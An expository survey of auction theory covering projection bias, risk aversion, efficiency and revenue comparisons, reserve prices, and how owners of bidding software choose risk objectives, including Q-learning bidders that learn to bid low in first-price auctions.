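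In the model, a bidder puts weight ρ on the belief that every rival has the same valuation as they do, and weight 1 − ρ on the true distribution. They correctly predict how someone with any given valuation would bid, and misjudge only how likely each valuation is.

Suppose ρ = 0.5 and everyone bids half their valuation, so a bidder with a valuation of 80 bids 40. Under the true distribution, this bid wins 80 per cent of the time. Against an identical rival it ties and wins half the time, so the bidder puts the overall chance of winning at 65 per cent. A bid of 40.01 would beat the identical rival for certain and raise the perceived chance to 90 per cent. Everyone therefore wants to bid slightly more than their imagined identical rival, and no fixed bid function can be an equilibrium. Breitmoser proves that bidders instead randomise at or above the usual equilibrium bid and choose the higher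 bids in their range more often. The proof covers two versions of the two-bidder auction, one where private valuations cluster around an unknown common level and one where the item is worth the same to everybody.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues object that this model makes bidders biased but fully aware of everyone's bias, including how rivals will respond to it. They also dislike that overbidding in the model comes entirely from randomisation. In their alternative, a bidder thinks each rival's valuation is closer to their own than it really is:

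perceived valuation = α × own valuation + (1 − α) × rival's true valuation.

Bidders don't notice that they do this, and they think everyone else sees the same distribution as they do. With α = 0.2, a bidder with a valuation of 80 thinks the rival's is uniform between 16 and 96 instead of 0 and 100. A risk-neutral bidder in a symmetric first-price auction bids what they expect the strongest rival's valuation to be, given that it is lower than their own. The bidder with a valuation of 80 therefore bids 48, the midpoint of 16 and 80, instead of 40. A bidder with a valuation of 20 underestimates the rival's average valuation but still overbids, bidding 12 instead of 10, because they think a rival they can beat has a valuation between 4 and 20.

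In general, the bid is a weighted average of the risk-neutral bid and the bidder's own valuation. For two bidders with uniform valuations it is

b = (1 + α)v/2,

so α = 0.2 gives 0.6v. The aggressive bidder in the false-consensus example could therefore be risk-neutral after all, with a mistaken belief about valuations instead of an unusual utility function.

Changing the number of bidders can distinguish the two explanations. With N bidders, projection gives a bid of (N − 1 + α)v/N, which rises more slowly with N than the bid of a bidder with a fixed CRRA exponent. A CRRA exponent fitted to a projecting bidder's bids would therefore rise as rivals join. In their student data, Bajari and Hortacsu found that the exponent rose from 0.47 with three bidders to 0.78 with six. But an α that fits the three-bidder estimate predicts only about 0.53 with six, so projection would explain a small part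 of the rise.

### Breitmoser's reanalysis of seven experiments

Breitmoser tested type projection on data that earlier studies had used to support rival theories. The experiments included private-value auctions and auctions in which the item had the same unknown value for every bidder. He treated subjects as inexperienced in their first five auctions and as experienced in their last five.

Overbidding was significant in 15 of 18 comparisons. Individual subjects' bids varied about as much late in a session as early on, which Breitmoser takes as a sign that they randomised deliberately. But Neugebauer and Selten's subjects kept changing their bids in response to wins and losses, which would also look like randomisation to someone who ignored the order of the bids. In private-value auctions most bids were near the top of the range with a tail of low ones, as type projection predicts. In common-value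 auctions the tail was on the high side, which contradicts every model he considered.

He then fitted each model to the bids, letting the parameters vary between subjects. He also fitted each model to one kind of auction at a time and used it to predict bids in the others. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Inexperienced, fit | Inexperienced, prediction | Experienced, fit | Experienced, prediction |
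|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit only | 4108 | 4261 | 4005 | 4069 |
| Risk aversion | 3911 | 4203 | 3573 | 3799 |
| Type projection | 3742 | 4034 | 3377 | 3686 |

Type projection does best in every column. Pooling private-value and common-value auctions puts risk aversion at a disadvantage, however, because risk aversion doesn't affect the equilibrium in the common-value auctions that Breitmoser studied. A theory that explains both kinds of auction is attractive, but these totals don't show how much better projection does than risk aversion when valuations are private.

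Adding risk aversion to type projection did not significantly improve the fit and made predictions worse. But it lowered the error score from 3508 to 2916 when Breitmoser inferred experienced subjects' private information from their bids, a task that matters to analysts of field auctions. Risk attitude may therefore still matter for estimating valuations, even if projection predicts the bids well without it.

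The average ρ was close to 0.5 for both inexperienced and experienced subjects, and Breitmoser concludes that projection is a stable feature of bidding. But in some types of auction, ρ changed a lot with experience. It rose only from 0.42 to 0.46 when private valuations were independent, but from 0.30 to 0.65 when they clustered around a common level. In first-price auctions with a common value, it fell from 1 to 0.28, partly because subjects who went bankrupt had left the experiment.

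Breitmoser's comparison of identical and differing bidders supports the case against symmetry. Letting parameters vary between people improved the fit for both inexperienced and experienced subjects, but it improved the predictions only for experienced subjects. The prediction score for this group fell from 4030 to 3599, where lower is better. Breitmoser suggests that people have to understand the auction before their individual preferences show in their bids.

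### Do bidders have wrong expectations?

Experimenters can test explanations based on wrong beliefs by observing what subjects expect. In *Expectations in first-price auctions*, Kirchkamp and Reiß recorded expectations separately from bids and found that wrong expectations explain underbidding, if they explain anything. In a later talk, *Risk, Expectations and Bidding in First Price Auctions*, Kirchkamp reported that deviations from equilibrium came from subjects who did not choose the best bid given their own expectations.

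"Best reply" here means the bid that maximises expected profit. Reiss and Kirchkamp's *Out-of-equilibrium bids in first-price auctions* lists risk aversion, regret and random mistakes as possible reasons for choosing a different bid. Their approach therefore suggests that differences in utility, or errors, explain these choices, and it provides the most direct evidence against projection as the main cause of overbidding in the laboratory.

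Projection might still matter outside the laboratory. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suspect that it has little effect when an experimenter assigns valuations as sums of money, because people have a fair idea of what money is worth to others. They expect more projection in sales of houses or art. Breitmoser also expects it to be stronger in the field, where nobody announces the distribution of valuations. If they are right, the experiments he reanalysed are poorly suited to detecting it.

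Projection can't explain overbidding in second-price auctions with private values, because the best bid there doesn't depend on beliefs about rivals. Both papers accept this, and Breitmoser suggests spite or joy of winning instead. In third-price auctions, projection lowers bids in Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' model, as risk aversion does. The model therefore fits Kagel and Levin's results with five bidders but not with ten.

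### What is left of the common prior

Under false consensus about utility, the bidders share a correct belief about the distribution of valuations, but one is certain that both are risk-neutral and the other is certain that both have η = 2/3. No common prior could produce both beliefs, because each bidder rules out the other's actual utility function. Each plays an equilibrium strategy for the auction they imagine, but the two strategies together are not an equilibrium of the actual auction.

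The usual solution is Cox and colleagues' assumption that exponents are private but everyone knows their distribution in the population. With two bidders and uniform valuations, people then bid exactly as they would under false consensus, except when they bid more than any risk-neutral bidder would. An analyst who sees mostly lower bids therefore can't tell whether bidders know the distribution of exponents, though this hardly matters for predicting those bids. The result depends on uniform valuations, which make the chance of winning proportional to the bid. With most other valuation distributions, a bidder's best bid depends on how aggressively the rival bids, so a wrong belief about the rival's utility changes bids at low valuations too.

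Experience can correct some wrong beliefs more easily than others. In the example with bids of 0.5v and 0.6v, the risk-neutral bidder expects to win half of the auctions but wins only five in twelve. If they learned only whether they had won, they would need about 140 auctions before the shortfall reached two standard errors. If they also saw the winning bids, a single bid above 50 would prove them wrong, and the rival bids that much in one auction in six on average. Projection of valuations can be harder to notice. In Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' model, a bidder with a valuation of 80 correctly expects to win 80 per cent of the time, so a bidder who sees the price only after winning may never find evidence of the mistake.

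They also argue that a rational bidder who knows that rivals project should overbid too. This is wrong when valuations are uniform, because projecting rivals bid a fixed fraction of their valuations, so the best reply is still v/2. They are right that the rational bidder earns less than it would against rational rivals and cannot easily exploit the others' mistake.

Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for work on auctions, thought that the rules of an auction can be common knowledge but that one bidder's beliefs about another's preferences usually are not. He wanted theorists to keep weakening such common-knowledge assumptions and to look for trading rules that work without them. *Incentive Efficiency of Double Auctions* (Wilson, 1985) gives an example, the double auction, in which many buyers and sellers submit sealed bids and offers. For a specified class of markets,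 no other trading rule is sure to be better for every trader, whatever their preferences.

For a single item with private valuations, the second-price auction comes closest to what Wilson wanted, because the best bid doesn't depend on beliefs about rivals. A projecting bidder may mispredict the price but will still bid correctly. The auction loses this property if bidders are spiteful, or if the item's value depends partly on something rivals know more about.

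In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris turn Wilson's criticism into a general theory. They let bidders hold many different beliefs about each other and ask when a rule that works for all those beliefs must also leave each bidder with no reason to change their action after learning everyone's private information. The two requirements are equivalent in some settings, including one where utility is linear in money and the designer can choose payments freely. That setting allows almost any belief about rivals but still assumes every bidder is risk-neutral.

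## Who wins, what the seller earns, and when the symmetric model is good enough

A seller usually has to choose an auction format without knowing how cautious the bidders are. The choice affects both who gets the item and what they pay, and the format that is best for one can be worse for the other.

### When the highest bidder is not the one who values the item most

When a risk-neutral bidder and a cautious one with η = 0.5 know each other's exponents, the item in a first-price auction can go to the bidder who values it less. If the risk-neutral bidder's valuation is 80, they bid 43.1. The cautious bidder bids more than that with any valuation above about 69, and so wins with a lower valuation if theirs is between 69 and 80. Each bidder has the higher valuation half of the time, but the cautious one wins about 58 per cent of auctions, so the bidder with the lower valuation wins about 8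 per cent of them.

These mistakes lower the item's average value to the winner only slightly, from 66.7 to 66.3, because they happen only when the two valuations are fairly close. The loss is larger in the extreme case where the cautious bidder's exponent is close to zero, so that they want to win even for a tiny profit. The wrong bidder then wins a quarter of the auctions, and the average value falls to 62.5.

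Unequal risk attitudes do not affect who wins a second-price auction if valuations are certain and bidders care only about their own profit. Both bidders bid their valuations whatever their exponents, so the one with the higher valuation always wins. Unequal spite does affect who wins. Suppose one bidder is spiteful, with s = 0.25, and the other bids truthfully. The spiteful bidder's best bid is (v + 100s)/(1 + s), which is 68 for a valuation of 60, so they outbid a rival who values the item at 65.

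### Bounds on the loss

Computer scientists measure this kind of loss by the price of anarchy, the lowest possible ratio of the value an auction achieves in equilibrium to the highest value it could achieve. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, give the known bounds for bidders who maximise expected profit and never bid above their valuations. A first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the possible value, or 63 per cent, and at least 1 − 1/e², or 86.5 per cent, if valuations are independent. They also prove that close competition limits the loss. If the second-highest valuation is always at least a fraction α of the average highest one, the first bound rises to

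(1 − 1/e) + α/e,

which is 82 per cent for α = 0.5.

Zhuang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Price of Anarchy for First Price Auction with Risk-Averse Bidders*, look for similar bounds when bidders are risk-averse. They give all bidders the same utility function and add up everyone's utility, including the seller's. The worst case is half the best possible total if the seller has that utility function too, and zero if the seller is risk-neutral.

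These bounds mostly measure utility lost because of the price the winner pays, rather than because the wrong bidder wins. With risk-neutral bidders, a payment lowers the winner's utility by as much as it raises the seller's, so total utility depends only on the winner's valuation. With curved utility functions, it also depends on the price. Suppose the winner and the seller both have square-root utility and the item is worth 100 to the winner. Their utilities add up to 14.1 if the price is 50, but only to 10 if it is zero. The worst case of one half already occurs with a single bidder who pays nothing and whose utility hardly rises between half their valuation and all of it, so it doesn't require the wrong bidder to win.

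Another cause of the zero is that multiplying a bidder's utility function by ten changes none of their bids but changes how much their utility counts relative to a risk-neutral seller's money. Zhuang and colleagues get a positive bound by rejecting outcomes in which somebody loses and by requiring the utility of an amount v to stay between v/β and αv, where α and β are any two fixed numbers of at least 1. The auction then achieves at least the smaller of 1/(2α) and 1/(4β), which is 1/8 if α and β are both 2.

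Part of their proof for risk-averse sellers also treats average utility as the utility of the average, which is wrong for a curved function. The bound of one half still holds, because the proof can be repaired using the fact that a bidder who switches to bidding half their valuation never gets less than zero. They acknowledge that how much is lost through misallocation alone is still an open question. In the two-bidder examples above, this loss is 0.6 per cent and 6 per cent.

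### Revenue when bidders differ in several ways

The usual comparison of revenue between auction formats assumes that the same bidder wins in each. This assumption fails if bidders' risk attitudes differ, because the more cautious bidder wins more often in a first-price auction than in a second-price one. Che and Gale (2006), in *Revenue comparisons for auctions when bidders have arbitrary types*, gave a proof that doesn't need this assumption. It shows that a first-price auction earns at least as much as a second-price auction even if bidders differ in valuation, risk aversion, cash and access to credit all at once.

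Their argument uses an imaginary benchmark bidder who is risk-neutral and has unlimited money. It matches each real bid to the valuation at which the benchmark bidder would bid the same amount. Suppose half of all bidders have η = 1 and half have η = 0.5, and each bidder's η is private. In the first-price auction, a cautious bidder (η = 0.5) with a valuation of 60 bids 40. The benchmark bidder would bid 40 only with a valuation of 80, so the cautious bidder competes like a risk-neutral bidder who values the item at 80. In the second-price auction, the cautious bidder bids 60.

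The general proof depends on showing that benchmark valuations are at least as high overall as second-price bids. Suppose the benchmark bidder would bid 45 with a valuation of 90, and a real bidder bids less than 45. The real bidder has turned down an extra chance of winning that the benchmark bidder was willing to pay for. Risk aversion makes that extra chance more attractive, so the item must be worth no more than 90 to the real bidder, who would therefore bid at most 90 in a second-price auction. The same reasoning applies at every bid level. First-price revenue is at least the average second-highest benchmark valuation, and second-price revenue is the average second-highest bid, so the first-price auction earns at least as much. In the example with two bidders, it earns about 38, compared with 33.3.

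Limited money works in the same direction. A bidder who values an item at 80, has 50 in cash and borrows at 20 per cent interest would pay at most 75, because spending the 50 and repaying 30 on a loan of 25 adds up to 80. First-price bids are lower, so they require less borrowing.

Che and Gale extend the result to risk-averse bidders who do not maximise expected utility, as long as small changes in the odds affect their preferences smoothly. This matters because experiments have not settled whether bidders are cautious because they dislike risk or because they misjudge the odds.

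The result has several limits:

- Each bidder's characteristics must be an independent draw from the same population.
- Bidders may be risk-neutral or risk-averse but not risk-seeking.
- Losing must always give zero utility, which rules out spite and regret about a missed win.
- The first-price auction must have a symmetric equilibrium, which they assume rather than prove.

In the example where the bidders know that one has η = 1 and the other η = 0.5, the first-price auction again earns more than the second-price auction (38.6 versus 33.3). This ranking may not hold if their valuations also come from different distributions. In one of Maskin and Riley's examples with risk-neutral bidders, the open auction earned at least twice as much as the first-price auction, and slight risk aversion would hardly close that gap.

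Risk-neutral bidders earn less in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction when other bidders are risk-averse. In the population with equal numbers of both types, a risk-neutral bidder with a valuation of 80 bids 40 in a first-price auction and wins 70 per cent of the time, for an expected profit of 28. The same bidder's expected profit in a second-price auction is 32.

### Insurance against losing and risk after winning

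Risk aversion raises bids in some auctions and lowers them in others. Pease and Whitmeyer explain both effects by asking which of two bids is safer. They call one bid safer than another if any bidder who prefers it would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse.

Consider a first-price bidder with a valuation of 80 who is choosing between 40 and 50.

| Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding 40 | Profit from bidding 50 |
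|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Between 40 and 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Above 50 | 0 | 0 |

When the two bids lead to different results, the higher bid always earns 30, while the lower one earns either 40 or nothing. The higher bid therefore works like insurance against losing, and the premium is the 10 the bidder gives up when the lower bid would also have won.

Now suppose the item turns out to be worth either 40 or 120, with equal probability, in a second-price auction. If the rival bids 70, a bid of 60 loses and is certain to earn zero, while a bid of 80 wins and earns either 50 or −30, so the lower bid is now the safer one. A risk-neutral bidder would bid 80, the item's average value, but a bidder with utility 1 − e^(−x/40) would bid only about 63.

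A first-price auction for such an item involves both risks. Pease and Whitmeyer show that when the payoff from losing the auction is known, the higher bid can be safer only if none of the extra wins it brings could turn out to be a loss. A cautious company bidding for a mine of unknown size may therefore bid more or less than a risk-neutral one.

Their equilibrium results assume that all bidders in an auction have the same utility function. They compare a group of identical bidders with a more risk-averse group, also identical to one another, and consider only equilibria in which everyone uses the same increasing bid function. Under these assumptions, the more risk-averse group bids at least as much in a first-price auction with known valuations, and at most as much in a second-price auction with a risky prize. The comparison of two bids also applies to a single bidder whose rivals have different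 utility functions, but only if the rivals' bids stay the same.

Che and Gale's ranking can still apply when the prize is risky. If a bidder's uncertainty is unrelated to what rivals know, the bidder's expected utility from winning still falls faster and faster as the price rises, which is the condition the ranking requires. But if rivals hold relevant information, as in an oil lease auction, the ranking no longer applies. Pease and Whitmeyer point out that two classic results then conflict. Sellers earn more from second-price formats when bidders are risk-neutral and their information is related, but more from first-price formats when bidders are risk-averse and have private valuations. Pease and Whitmeyer do not offer a general ranking.

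### Replacing unequal bidders with average ones

The best defence of the symmetric model is that small differences between bidders may hardly affect the total. Fibich and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call the averaging principle. If k participants in a model have characteristics μ₁ to μ_k with an average of μ̄, then

F(μ₁, …, μ_k) = F(μ̄, …, μ̄) + an error of order ε²,

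where F is the outcome of interest and ε is the largest deviation from the average, as a fraction of the average. A deviation of 10 per cent should therefore cause an error of roughly 1 per cent.

The outcome must stay the same if two participants swap characteristics, and it must be twice differentiable near the point where everyone is identical, which rules out jumps and kinks there. Revenue in a first-price auction meets the first condition, because the seller earns the same whether bidder 1 or bidder 2 is the cautious one.

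The proof takes one step. Because participants are interchangeable, a small change in one participant's characteristic has the same effect on the outcome no matter which participant it is. The participants' deviations from their average add up to zero, so their first-order effects cancel and only second-order and higher terms remain.

Consider two bidders with exponents of 0.8 and 0.7 who know each other's exponents. Two identical bidders with η = 0.75 would bring the seller 66.67/1.75, or 38.10. Raising one bidder's exponent by 0.05 lowers revenue by about 0.54, and lowering the other's by 0.05 raises it by about the same amount. Expanding the two equilibrium equations to second order gives

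revenue ≈ 38.10 + 7.9d²,

where d is each bidder's distance from 0.75. For d = 0.05 the remaining error is 0.02. The table also gives the results for exponents of 1 and 0.5, which have the same average but are five times as far from it.

| | Both 0.75 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 38.10 | 38.12 | 38.60 |
| Average value to the winner | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Auctions won by the lower valuation | None | 1.5% | 7.8% |
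| Profit of the less cautious bidder | 14.3 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| Profit of the more cautious bidder | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

Even when the bidders' exponents are 1 and 0.5, a model that gives both bidders the average level of risk aversion predicts revenue to within 1.3 per cent. Treating both as risk-neutral gives a predicted revenue of 33.3, an error about ten times as large. Getting the average level of risk aversion right therefore matters much more for predicting revenue than knowing which bidder is more cautious.

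Fibich and colleagues show that the geometric and harmonic averages also work when differences are small. The geometric average of 1 and 0.5 is about 0.71, which predicts revenue of 39.1. This is too high by almost as much as the arithmetic average's prediction of 38.10 is too low.

Most published applications to auctions concern unequal valuations. *Revenue Equivalence in Asymmetric Auctions* (Fibich et al., 2004) found that when valuation distributions differ only slightly, revenue may differ between formats only in the third or fourth digit. *Auctions with almost homogeneous bidders* (Lebrun, 2009) proved that the first-price equilibrium is differentiable around the symmetric case, as the principle requires. Numerical errors in revenue were typically below 1 per cent even for moderate differences.

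Fibich and colleagues state their auction theorem for bidders with different valuation distributions but the same attitude to risk. Their general theorem covers different exponents only if revenue is also twice differentiable in those exponents. In the two-bidder example, the calculated errors grow with the square of the difference between the exponents, which is consistent with this condition but doesn't prove that it holds in other auctions.

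### What averaging leaves out

The share of auctions in the table with the wrong winner grows in proportion to the difference between bidders, while the error in revenue grows with the square of that difference. The share meets the first condition because swapping the bidders doesn't change it. It fails the second because it is zero when the bidders are identical and rises whichever one becomes more cautious, which creates a kink. The principle does apply to the item's average value to the winner, because when bidders are nearly identical, the wrong one wins only if their valuations are almost the same.

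Each bidder's profit and chance of winning don't meet the first condition, because they depend on which bidder is cautious. Bichler and colleagues are interested in this difference between the bidders in the auction where one bids 0.5v and the other 0.6v, so an accurate revenue forecast doesn't answer their objection. A firm deciding whether to enter an auction needs to know its own profit, and a regulator worried about one firm winning too often needs to know each firm's chances.

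Large differences between bidders can make the symmetric model inaccurate. If one bidder is risk-neutral and the other's exponent is close to zero, the first-price auction earns 49.3. A symmetric model that gives both bidders the average exponent of 0.5 predicts 44.4, which is 10 per cent too low. The exponents estimated for Zeithammer and Stich's buyers vary almost this much, as do those for the firms in the Russian paper tenders, although estimation error probably exaggerates both ranges.

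Risk attitude affects prices less as the number of bidders grows, so an analyst forecasting revenue from a sale with ten similar bidders can reasonably use one average exponent. If only two firms are bidding, the equilibrium with unequal exponents is also worth calculating, especially if the result depends on who wins.

### Choosing a format and a reserve price

If the seller mainly wants the item to go to whoever values it most, the second-price auction is the safer choice, as long as bidders know their valuations and don't want to hurt each other. If the seller wants revenue from risk-averse bidders who look alike before the auction, the first-price auction should earn more. The case for it is weaker if one bidder is known to be much stronger, or if bidders have information about each other's valuations. In the examples above, choosing the first-price auction raises revenue by about 5 points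 and lowers the winner's average valuation by less than half a point, so the seller's gain comes almost entirely from the bidders.

A seller who knows each buyer's attitude to risk can treat buyers differently, for example by giving one of them the right to match the highest bid. *The Effect of a Right-of-First-Refusal Clause in a First-Price Auction* shows that this right can raise revenue when there are two buyers and the seller knows their risk aversion. If the seller doesn't know it, then under some conditions the right cannot raise revenue.

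The seller also chooses a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. A higher reserve makes some bidders pay more but makes a sale less likely. With risk-neutral bidders, the best reserve is the same in first-price and second-price auctions. Hu, Matthews and Zou (2010), in *Risk Aversion and Optimal Reserve Prices in First and Second-Price Auctions*, proved that the best reserve is lower in the first-price auction if the bidders or the seller are risk-averse. Risk-averse bidders already bid high in that auction, so they raise their bids less in response to a higher reserve.

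For example, suppose the seller has no use for the item and two bidders share an exponent η. With valuations uniform between 0 and 100 and a reserve of r, a bidder with η = 0.5 bids

b = (2v + r³/v²)/3.

Revenue is highest when r = 100/e, or about 36.8. The table compares this with other exponents.

| Bidders' exponent | Best first-price reserve | Best second-price reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
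| 0.75 | 46.5 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 36.8 | 50.0 |

With η = 0.5, lowering the first-price reserve from 50 to 36.8 raises revenue from 44.7 to 45.6 and reduces the chance that the item goes unsold from 25 to 13.5 per cent. A risk-averse seller should set a lower reserve in both formats, because failing to sell is the worst outcome.

Hu and colleagues assume identical bidders. In *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, Fibich and Gavious (2003) derived approximations for the best reserve when valuation distributions differ slightly, but there is no equivalent result for unequal exponents. The reserve does not have to be exact, however. A seller who doesn't know whether both bidders have η = 1 or both have η = 0.5 would lose less than half a point of revenue in either case by setting it at 46.5.

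## Bidding programs whose owners choose the objective

A company that bids through software can choose the risk attitude it bids with by choosing what the program maximises. A seller setting a reserve price has to take that attitude as given. A company that wants profit may earn more with a program that maximises something slightly different from profit in each auction, because rivals' programs may respond to the choice.

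### Choosing a risk exponent

Bichler and colleagues model the choice of objective as a two-stage game. First, two owners each pick a risk exponent η for their program. The programs then play the auction equilibrium for that pair of exponents, with valuations distributed uniformly between 0 and 100. The owners care only about expected profit, so a program's utility function matters to them only through the bids it produces. The model is meant for markets like display advertising, where the same companies bid against each other thousands of times and luck averages out.

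A risk-seeking program, with an exponent above 1, bids low, accepting a smaller chance of winning for a larger profit if it wins. The table gives one owner's expected profit in the first-price auction.

| Own exponent | Rival chooses 1 | Rival chooses 1.10 | Rival chooses 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.75 | 17.19 | 18.00 |
| 1.10 | 16.86 | 17.39 | 18.24 |
| 1.25 | 17.11 | 17.70 | 18.48 |

An owner earns the most by choosing an exponent of 1.25, the highest on offer, whatever the rival chooses. If both owners choose it, each earns 18.5 instead of the 16.7 they would earn if both were risk-neutral, and the seller's revenue falls from 33.3 to 29.6. When Bichler and colleagues offered only risk neutrality and exponents below 1, both owners stayed risk-neutral. They report the same pattern with three bidders and with normally distributed valuations, but don't publish the tables for those cases.

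Most of each owner's gain comes from the other owner's choice. An owner who moves from 1 to 1.25 against a risk-neutral rival raises their own profit by about 0.4 and the rival's by 1.3.

### Why a soft program softens its rival

The most profitable reply to a rival that bids any fixed fraction of its valuation is still v/2, capped at the rival's highest bid. A rival that bids a smaller fraction therefore gives a reason to bid less only at high valuations. For example, a program that bid v/2.25, the symmetric formula for η = 1.25, would never bid more than 44.4, so a risk-neutral program with a valuation of 100 would waste money by bidding 50 against it. In equilibrium, the risk-neutral program lowers its highest bids, the other program raises its highest bids a little, and both have a top bid of 47.1.

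If one program is risk-neutral and the other has an exponent of 1 + ε, where ε is small, the two equilibrium equations give the risk-neutral program's bid as approximately

b = v/2 − 12.5ε(v/100)³.

With ε = 0.25, it bids about 3.1 less than usual at a valuation of 100 and 1.6 less at 80, but only 0.03 less at 20. These differences reflect the curvature of the bid functions, to which Bichler and colleagues attribute their result. If both programs used linear bid functions, neither would respond to the other.

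The soft program's owner gains from the rival's lower bids. Bidding softly loses the owner very little at first, because profit hardly changes when a bid moves slightly away from the most profitable one. If both programs start out risk-neutral, a small step of size ε towards risk-seeking gains the owner about 2.5ε and loses an amount proportional to ε², so a small enough step always raises the owner's profit.

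### Where the softening stops

The table ends at 1.25, so it can't show whether the owners would want to go further. Suppose both programs have the exponent η and one owner raises theirs slightly. Expanding the equilibrium equations around the symmetric case, that owner's profit changes, per unit of the exponent, by

100/(1 + η)² × [η(2η − 1)/(2(4η + 1)) − (η − 1)/3].

This is positive for any exponent below 2, zero at 2 and negative above it, so the owners would keep raising their programs' exponents well past 1.25. At η = 2, both programs bid v/3 and each owner earns 22.2. The seller also earns 22.2, a third less than the risk-neutral revenue. Neither owner gains from a small change in either direction, and an owner who alone returned to η = 1 would earn about 21.3.

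The computed profits are off by about a tenth of a point for two risk-neutral programs, and the error is similar for other exponents. When both exponents are 1.05, the exact symmetric profit, (100/3)η/(1 + η), is 17.07 and the computed one is 16.98. These errors are larger than some of the profit differences that determine which exponent is best. For example, switching from 1 to 1.05 against a risk-neutral rival gains about 0.1, but the computed profit falls from 16.749 to 16.747, which would wrongly favor staying risk-neutral. The advantage of 1.25 over 1 is between 0.36 and 0.51 in the table above, which is too large to be an error of this kind.

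### In the all-pay auction, both owners lose

Bichler and colleagues find that owners in an all-pay auction choose risk-averse programs instead. They call risk aversion a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does, and write that both owners would pick the strongest risk aversion available. They also conclude that the chosen exponents make bidding less aggressive and raise profits in both auction formats, but their own numbers for the all-pay auction do not support this.

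| Both owners choose | Profit each | Best alternative for one owner | Profit after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.51 | 0.95 | 16.65 |
| 0.95 | 16.13 | 0.80 | 16.20 |
| 0.90 | 15.73 | 0.80 | 15.74 |
| 0.85 | 15.30 | 0.75 | 15.26 |
| 0.80 | 14.81 | 0.85 | 14.75 |
| 0.75 | 14.24 | 0.80 | 14.22 |

Three of the six exponents, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, are equilibria. The strongest risk aversion, an exponent of 0.75, is not dominant, because it earns slightly less than risk neutrality against a risk-neutral rival. The margins between these choices are at most 0.06 at the three equilibria, while the computed profit for two risk-neutral programs is 0.16 below its exact value. The calculations are therefore too coarse to locate the equilibrium.

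The figures are accurate enough to show that joint risk aversion hurts the owners, reducing each one's profit from 16.5 to 14.2. Because the two programs are identical, the bidder with the higher valuation still wins, so the owners' entire loss goes to the seller, whose revenue rises from about 33 to 38. The programs bid less at low valuations, as Bichler and colleagues say, but they bid so much more at high ones that the average payment rises.

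The owners face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. With exponents of 1.25, they would earn 18.1 each, but either could then earn 18.4 by switching to a risk-neutral program. These results also depend on how a program values losses, which Bichler and colleagues do not define in their 2025 paper.

The result depends on which objectives owners can choose. In *Delegation in first-price all-pay auctions*, Konrad, Peters and Wärneryd (2004) let buyers hire agents and reward them for bids the buyers themselves would not make. Both buyers end up better off than without agents, and their contracts differ even though the buyers are identical. A grid of CRRA exponents may not include the objectives that would help all-pay bidders.

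### Does the rival know the objective?

Economists studied this question for managers long before they studied it for software. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) model competing firms whose owners choose how to pay their managers. If the firms compete by choosing quantities, owners reward production by more than the profit it brings, because rivals produce less when they face a manager who is sure to produce a lot. If the firms compete on price with differentiated goods, owners make their managers less eager to sell, which leads rivals to charge more too. A low bid in a first-price auction is like a high price, so the choice of soft programs fits the second case. Fershtman and Judd also found that uncertainty about costs brings the owners' contracts closer to profit maximisation.

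These results require rivals to see the contract. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz 1991) concludes that a secret contract cannot serve as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would give the agent the right incentives, and that owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that real contracts can work as commitments when these conditions fail. The conditions often fail with human agents, but they are easier to meet with software because a program has no preference for leisure. The case for secret commitments is therefore weaker with software.

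In the first-price example, suppose one owner switches to η = 1.25 and the rival doesn't find out. The rival keeps bidding v/2, and the soft program, bidding v/2.25, earns 16.5 instead of 16.7. If both owners have announced 1.25 and one secretly reverts to the most profitable reply, that owner earns 18.7 instead of 18.5. If both have announced 2, the secret switch brings a larger gain, from 22.2 to 24.1. Without a way to verify exponents, both owners would choose profit-maximising programs and earn 16.7 again.

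Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, identify an exception. In their example, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and if the second player refuses, both get nothing. Without an agent, the second player would accept $1, so the first offers only that. But the second player can pay to hire an agent whose contract rewards refusing the low offer. The first player can see that there is an agent but can't see the contract. They can still infer that nobody would pay for an agent who accepts $1, and therefore offer $5.

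This reasoning doesn't carry over to sealed bids. It applies only when one player moves after seeing that the other has hired an agent, and when hiring is costly enough to signal something. Everyone in an advertising auction uses software, so rivals can't infer a bidder's objective from the fact that it does.

Repeated auctions can also discourage an owner from secretly reverting to profit maximisation. Rivals can estimate the program's exponent from its past bids, so the owner gains only until they notice. But then bids stay low because owners fear their rivals' reaction, not because of the exponent. As Bichler and colleagues note, the theory of repeated games permits a great many such outcomes, so it doesn't single out the ones in their tables.

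### Programs that learn to bid low

Some programs bid below equilibrium even though nobody has given them a soft objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders that use Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each program keeps a score for every possible bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest score and sometimes tries another at random. After each auction, it moves the score of the bid it made 5 per cent of the way towards the sum of the profit just earned and the discounted value of its highest current score.

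Both bidders always valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In equilibrium they should both bid 0.95. Over 1,000 simulations of up to a million auctions each, revenue averaged 0.95 in the second-price auction but 0.24 in the first-price auction.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for the low bids in first-price auctions, and the evidence favoured the winner's incentive to win by as little as possible. Low bids still appeared when the programs experimented only with neighbouring bids, so difficulty in finding profitable bids doesn't explain them. Second-price programs that started from low bids raised them back to 0.95 if they experimented enough.

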